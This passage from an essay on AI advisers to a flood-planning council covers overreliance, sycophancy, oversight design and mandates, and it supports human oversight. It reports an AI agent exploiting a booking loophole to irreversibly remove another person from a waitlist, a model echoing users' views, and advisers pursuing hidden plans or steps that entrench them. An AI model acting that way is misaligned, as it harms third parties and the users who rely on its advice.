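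Reports of this kind probably overstate how closely people follow advice, because someone who takes half of it may still say they followed it. In the Korean pension experiment, where Choi and colleagues could measure the change, most people moved only about halfway towards the AI's portfolio. People who wrongly thought their own portfolio was clearly better than the AI's changed it as much as everybody else, but less of the change was towards the AI's. Overruling an adviser doesn't protect people if they do it because they overrate their own judgement.

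Today's models may also be too agreeable to impose a plan. In the charity experiment in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, ChatGPT-5.5 affirmed what the user was doing in 87% of conversations, while human advisers did so in 47%. It never challenged anyone outright. When the researchers asked it directly how much of the £97 to donate, it said all of it, all 20 times. The amounts it suggested in conversation averaged about £37, almost the same as the human advisers' average. A council with an adviser like this is more likely to hear its own short-sighted views repeated than to carry out a hidden long-run plan.

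The results are more worrying when the AI is wrong. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 low-confidence questions, 76 of which the model had answered incorrectly. People who saw the model's answers adopted the incorrect ones more than half the time. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people who received AI advice were less willing to admit ignorance, even when the advice was wrong and they earned money for accuracy. The researchers had chosen questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so it is unclear whether the effect is as strong with a more reliable adviser.

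Part of the trouble is that people judge advice by the wrong signs. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) cites studies in which users took fluent writing, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. A better model will write at least as fluently, even when it is mistaken.

None of this shows how often people hand over important decisions. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) count it as delegation when someone adopts an AI's recommendation in a consequential decision with little checking or thought. They conclude that there isn't enough evidence to say how common this is, since most studies measure intentions or rely on self-reports.

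A council that approves most of an AI's advice may still be in control, because most of a good adviser's advice should be approved. A more useful measure is how often the council approves bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) measures this by looking at cases where a person first disagreed with the AI, and comparing how often they then accepted its advice when the AI was right and when it was wrong.

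Nobody can yet tell which recommendations about 2060 are right, but a council could test whether it catches errors by planting some. Its auditor might add 20 flawed proposals a year to the real ones, with errors such as a wrong pipe size or an impossible price, and withdraw any that the council approves. If the council approves 18 of the 20, it has very little real authority left, but it would at least learn this before a flood.

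### The pressure to let advisers act

Even a council that checks carefully will face pressure to let the AI act directly. Gwern made the best-known version of this argument in 2016. When one part of a process gets faster, the slowest remaining part accounts for more of the total time. If human review takes half the time of each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. Removing the review is then the obvious way to make decisions faster.

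Gwern also argues that people stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of a computer, humans once contributed a good deal by choosing among the moves the program suggested. By about 2007, human errors, including misplaced mouse clicks, increasingly decided games.

These arguments are strong for share trading and chess, but weaker for large decisions about the distant future. Suppose a year's delay to the drains causes £1 million of extra damage. A month of review then costs about £83,000, on a project that gains the town £6 million. The review is worth it if it raises the chance of avoiding a £6 million mistake by at least 1.4 percentage points. Chess players also find out within hours whether overruling the program was wise, while councillors may wait decades.

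Small decisions are harder to review properly because there are so many of them. If maintaining the drains takes 5,000 decisions a year and each needs two hours of review, the council needs about six full-time reviewers. At three minutes each, one person could review them all in under two months, but could do little more than sign them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) suggests matching oversight to the task, with stricter control where people can't undo an action or easily check its result. That would leave most of the 5,000 decisions to the AI.

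People don't seem to make this distinction on their own. In *Delegating or Doing?*, Dizon, Sta. Maria and colleagues (2026) gave 73 students 16 tasks on a website, such as creating posts and deleting users. Some students had to work by hand, while others could use an AI assistant. The assistant saved clicks but no time. Students were no more reluctant to let it delete things than to let it look things up, and differences between individuals explained about half the variation in its use. The students had little to lose because these were practice accounts, but the result is a reason to build limits into the system instead of relying on each user's caution.

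A missing limit can cause quite ordinary harm. *AI Safety* describes an Australian who asked an AI agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling, and removed the person at the front of the list. The user immediately told it to undo this, but it couldn't restore the booking. An AI that only gave advice would have described the loophole, and the user could have decided against using it.

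Gwern also argues that acting makes an AI more intelligent. An AI that can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run should learn faster than one that takes whatever people supply. An agent can also choose only to answer questions, so the best agent should be at least as good as the best tool. This may well be true of ability, but it doesn't show that the agent will be as safe. The argument also covers many actions, such as choosing which rainfall records to read, that pose little threat to a town and are very different from choosing which contracts to sign.

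Steve Byrnes replied to Gwern that people will have to agree on a limit somewhere, since someone will always be tempted by a more powerful and less safe design. He thought oracles were a good place to stop because an outside auditor has some chance of verifying that an advanced AI only displays text on a screen, while a rule about how much an agent may affect the world would be blurry. He has since said that his post contains errors and no longer reflects his views. The text-only rule would still help catch an AI that signs contracts, but a council could approve everything the AI displays without breaking it.

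### Putting the goal in readable code

Bengio and colleagues accept that many users will want a system that acts. They would keep the Predictor free of goals and put any agency the system needs in the scaffold, where people can inspect it. In an example from *AI Safety*, the scaffold proposes installing a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the fault, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. Other code compares these estimates with fixed limits, then allows the patch, requests a new plan or refers the decision to a person.

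This is an improvement on an adviser with a hidden plan. The council can read the goal, which is to reduce flood damage until 2060 on a fixed budget, and can change it without retraining anything. In the tunnel example, the scaffold would have to record that it was proposing the storage tank as the first of three stages.

However, a few pages of ordinary code can't design a drainage system, so the plan still has to come from a person or another system. If the scaffold gets proposals from a language model, the council can read the request but not the model's internal reasoning. The Predictor's harm check on each proposal should catch a dangerous one. It may not catch a series of harmless-looking steps that slowly make the system impossible to replace, unless the scaffold also has it check their combined effect.

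### Several options in place of one

The adviser can leave more of the decision to the council simply by presenting several options without recommending one. Suppose the adviser offers three schemes to the council whose β is 0.5. Amounts are in millions of pounds.

| Scheme | Cost now | Damage prevented | Worth to the council today | Long-run gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full drains | 10 | 16 | −2 | 6 |
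| Smaller drains | 4 | 9 | 0.5 | 5 |
| Patch repairs | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

Offered only the full drains or nothing, the council builds nothing. Adding the smaller drains gets the town five-sixths of the possible gain, without pressure or false figures. But if the adviser also lists the patch repairs, the council picks those and the gain falls to 3. So whoever writes the list has a good deal of real authority, even when the numbers are accurate. The council could reduce this authority by setting rules for the list in advance, such as always including the scheme with the largest long-run gain and any option that a resident proposes.

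Options also don't reliably help people notice mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, seeing the model's two best answers made people much more accurate when the model was right, but didn't meaningfully help them when it was wrong. Asking people to answer parts of the question without seeing the model's answers avoided this uneven effect but lost most of the benefit, with accuracy 25 percentage points lower on the questions the model got right.

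The council's engineers could instead write down their own estimate before they see the AI's. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that, in one-off decisions, this kind of exercise reduces overreliance more reliably than explanations do. But three versions of it failed in a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence. The exercise also takes longer, and an engineer's first estimate may be just as short-sighted as the council's.

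### Rival advisers

Consulting several advisers makes it harder for any one of them to carry out a plan. If three advisers each make a serious mistake 10% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 10% of the time, which is no better than a single adviser. If half of each adviser's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, the majority is wrong about 5.8% of the time.

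AI advisers are likely to share blind spots. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn of a "monoculture of advice", in which many people go wrong together because they consulted similar systems. A town might therefore do better with one AI and a hydrologist willing to disagree with it than with three AIs.

Advisers can also have opposing jobs. *Behavioural feasible set* draws on work by Dewatripont and Tirole, who found that advocates give selective information but competition between them limits the damage. A council could pay one adviser to argue for each proposal and another to find out what it would commit the town to later. The second adviser would have a strong incentive to point out that the storage tank was the start of a £30 million tunnel.

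This takes time, since the council has to read and compare the reports. It may also make short-sightedness worse, because a council that doesn't want to spend money can follow whichever adviser gives it an excuse to wait. The council could prevent that by agreeing in advance to use the middle forecast.

Where the decision is an amount, the council can mix the AI's recommendation with one from a trusted older method. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) writes this as:

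decision = w × AI's recommendation + (1 − w) × reference recommendation

Suppose the AI recommends spending £10 million and the engineers' standard method gives £6 million. If w, the weight on the AI's recommendation, is 0.75, the council spends £9 million. An AI that exaggerates by £4 million then raises spending by only £3 million. But if the engineers' method is short-sighted, a quarter of its short-sightedness remains. Averaging also doesn't work for all-or-nothing choices, such as whether to build a tunnel.

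### A narrow mandate for a short-horizon system

The council can also make the long-range commitment itself, in advance, and leave an AI that plans no further than the next storm to carry it out. Aghion and Tirole note that many organizations divide formal authority this way. Shareholders, for example, vote on mergers and leave most other decisions to directors.

For example, the council might set aside £500,000 a year for cleaning culverts. Each cleaning costs £20,000, and a blocked culvert would cause £400,000 of damage in a storm. Under the mandate, the system orders a cleaning whenever the chance of a blockage in the next storm is above 5%. The system never has to plan for 2060, and nothing in this task rewards it for gaining a larger budget or influencing an election. The rule still keeps the culverts clear when it is repeated for decades. The long-run plan is in a public document that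 the council wrote.

This arrangement is the fastest because the AI can order a cleaning within minutes, but it corrects short-sightedness only where the council has foreseen the need. Suppose replacing an old pipe costs £200,000 and saves £20,000 a year for 30 years. A system that counts savings only until the next storm, or even over the next year, will never replace it, so the mandate has to include a replacement schedule. If a new danger appears in 2040, the decision goes back to the council, which may still be short-sighted. A separate long-range adviser can warn about the danger but can't authorize the work.

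The council also has to decide how easily its successors can end the mandate. If it expires every four years, it will need eight renewals by 2060. If each renewal has a one-in-four chance of failing, the mandate has about a 10% chance of lasting until then. Automatic renewal would improve those odds, but it would also make a bad mandate harder to end.

A notice period seems better for a present-biased council. Suppose cancelling the mandate saves £500,000 and leads to £800,000 of damage later. If the cancellation takes effect immediately, a council with a β of 0.5 counts the savings in full but the damage as only £400,000, so it cancels. If it has to give a year's notice, it also discounts the savings, to £250,000, and keeps the mandate. A notice period does little for a council that gives no weight to anything after the election.

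The notice should apply to the spending, not the AI. If the AI starts ordering pointless work, the council needs to be able to switch it off the same day and still have the £500,000 to pay people to clean the culverts.
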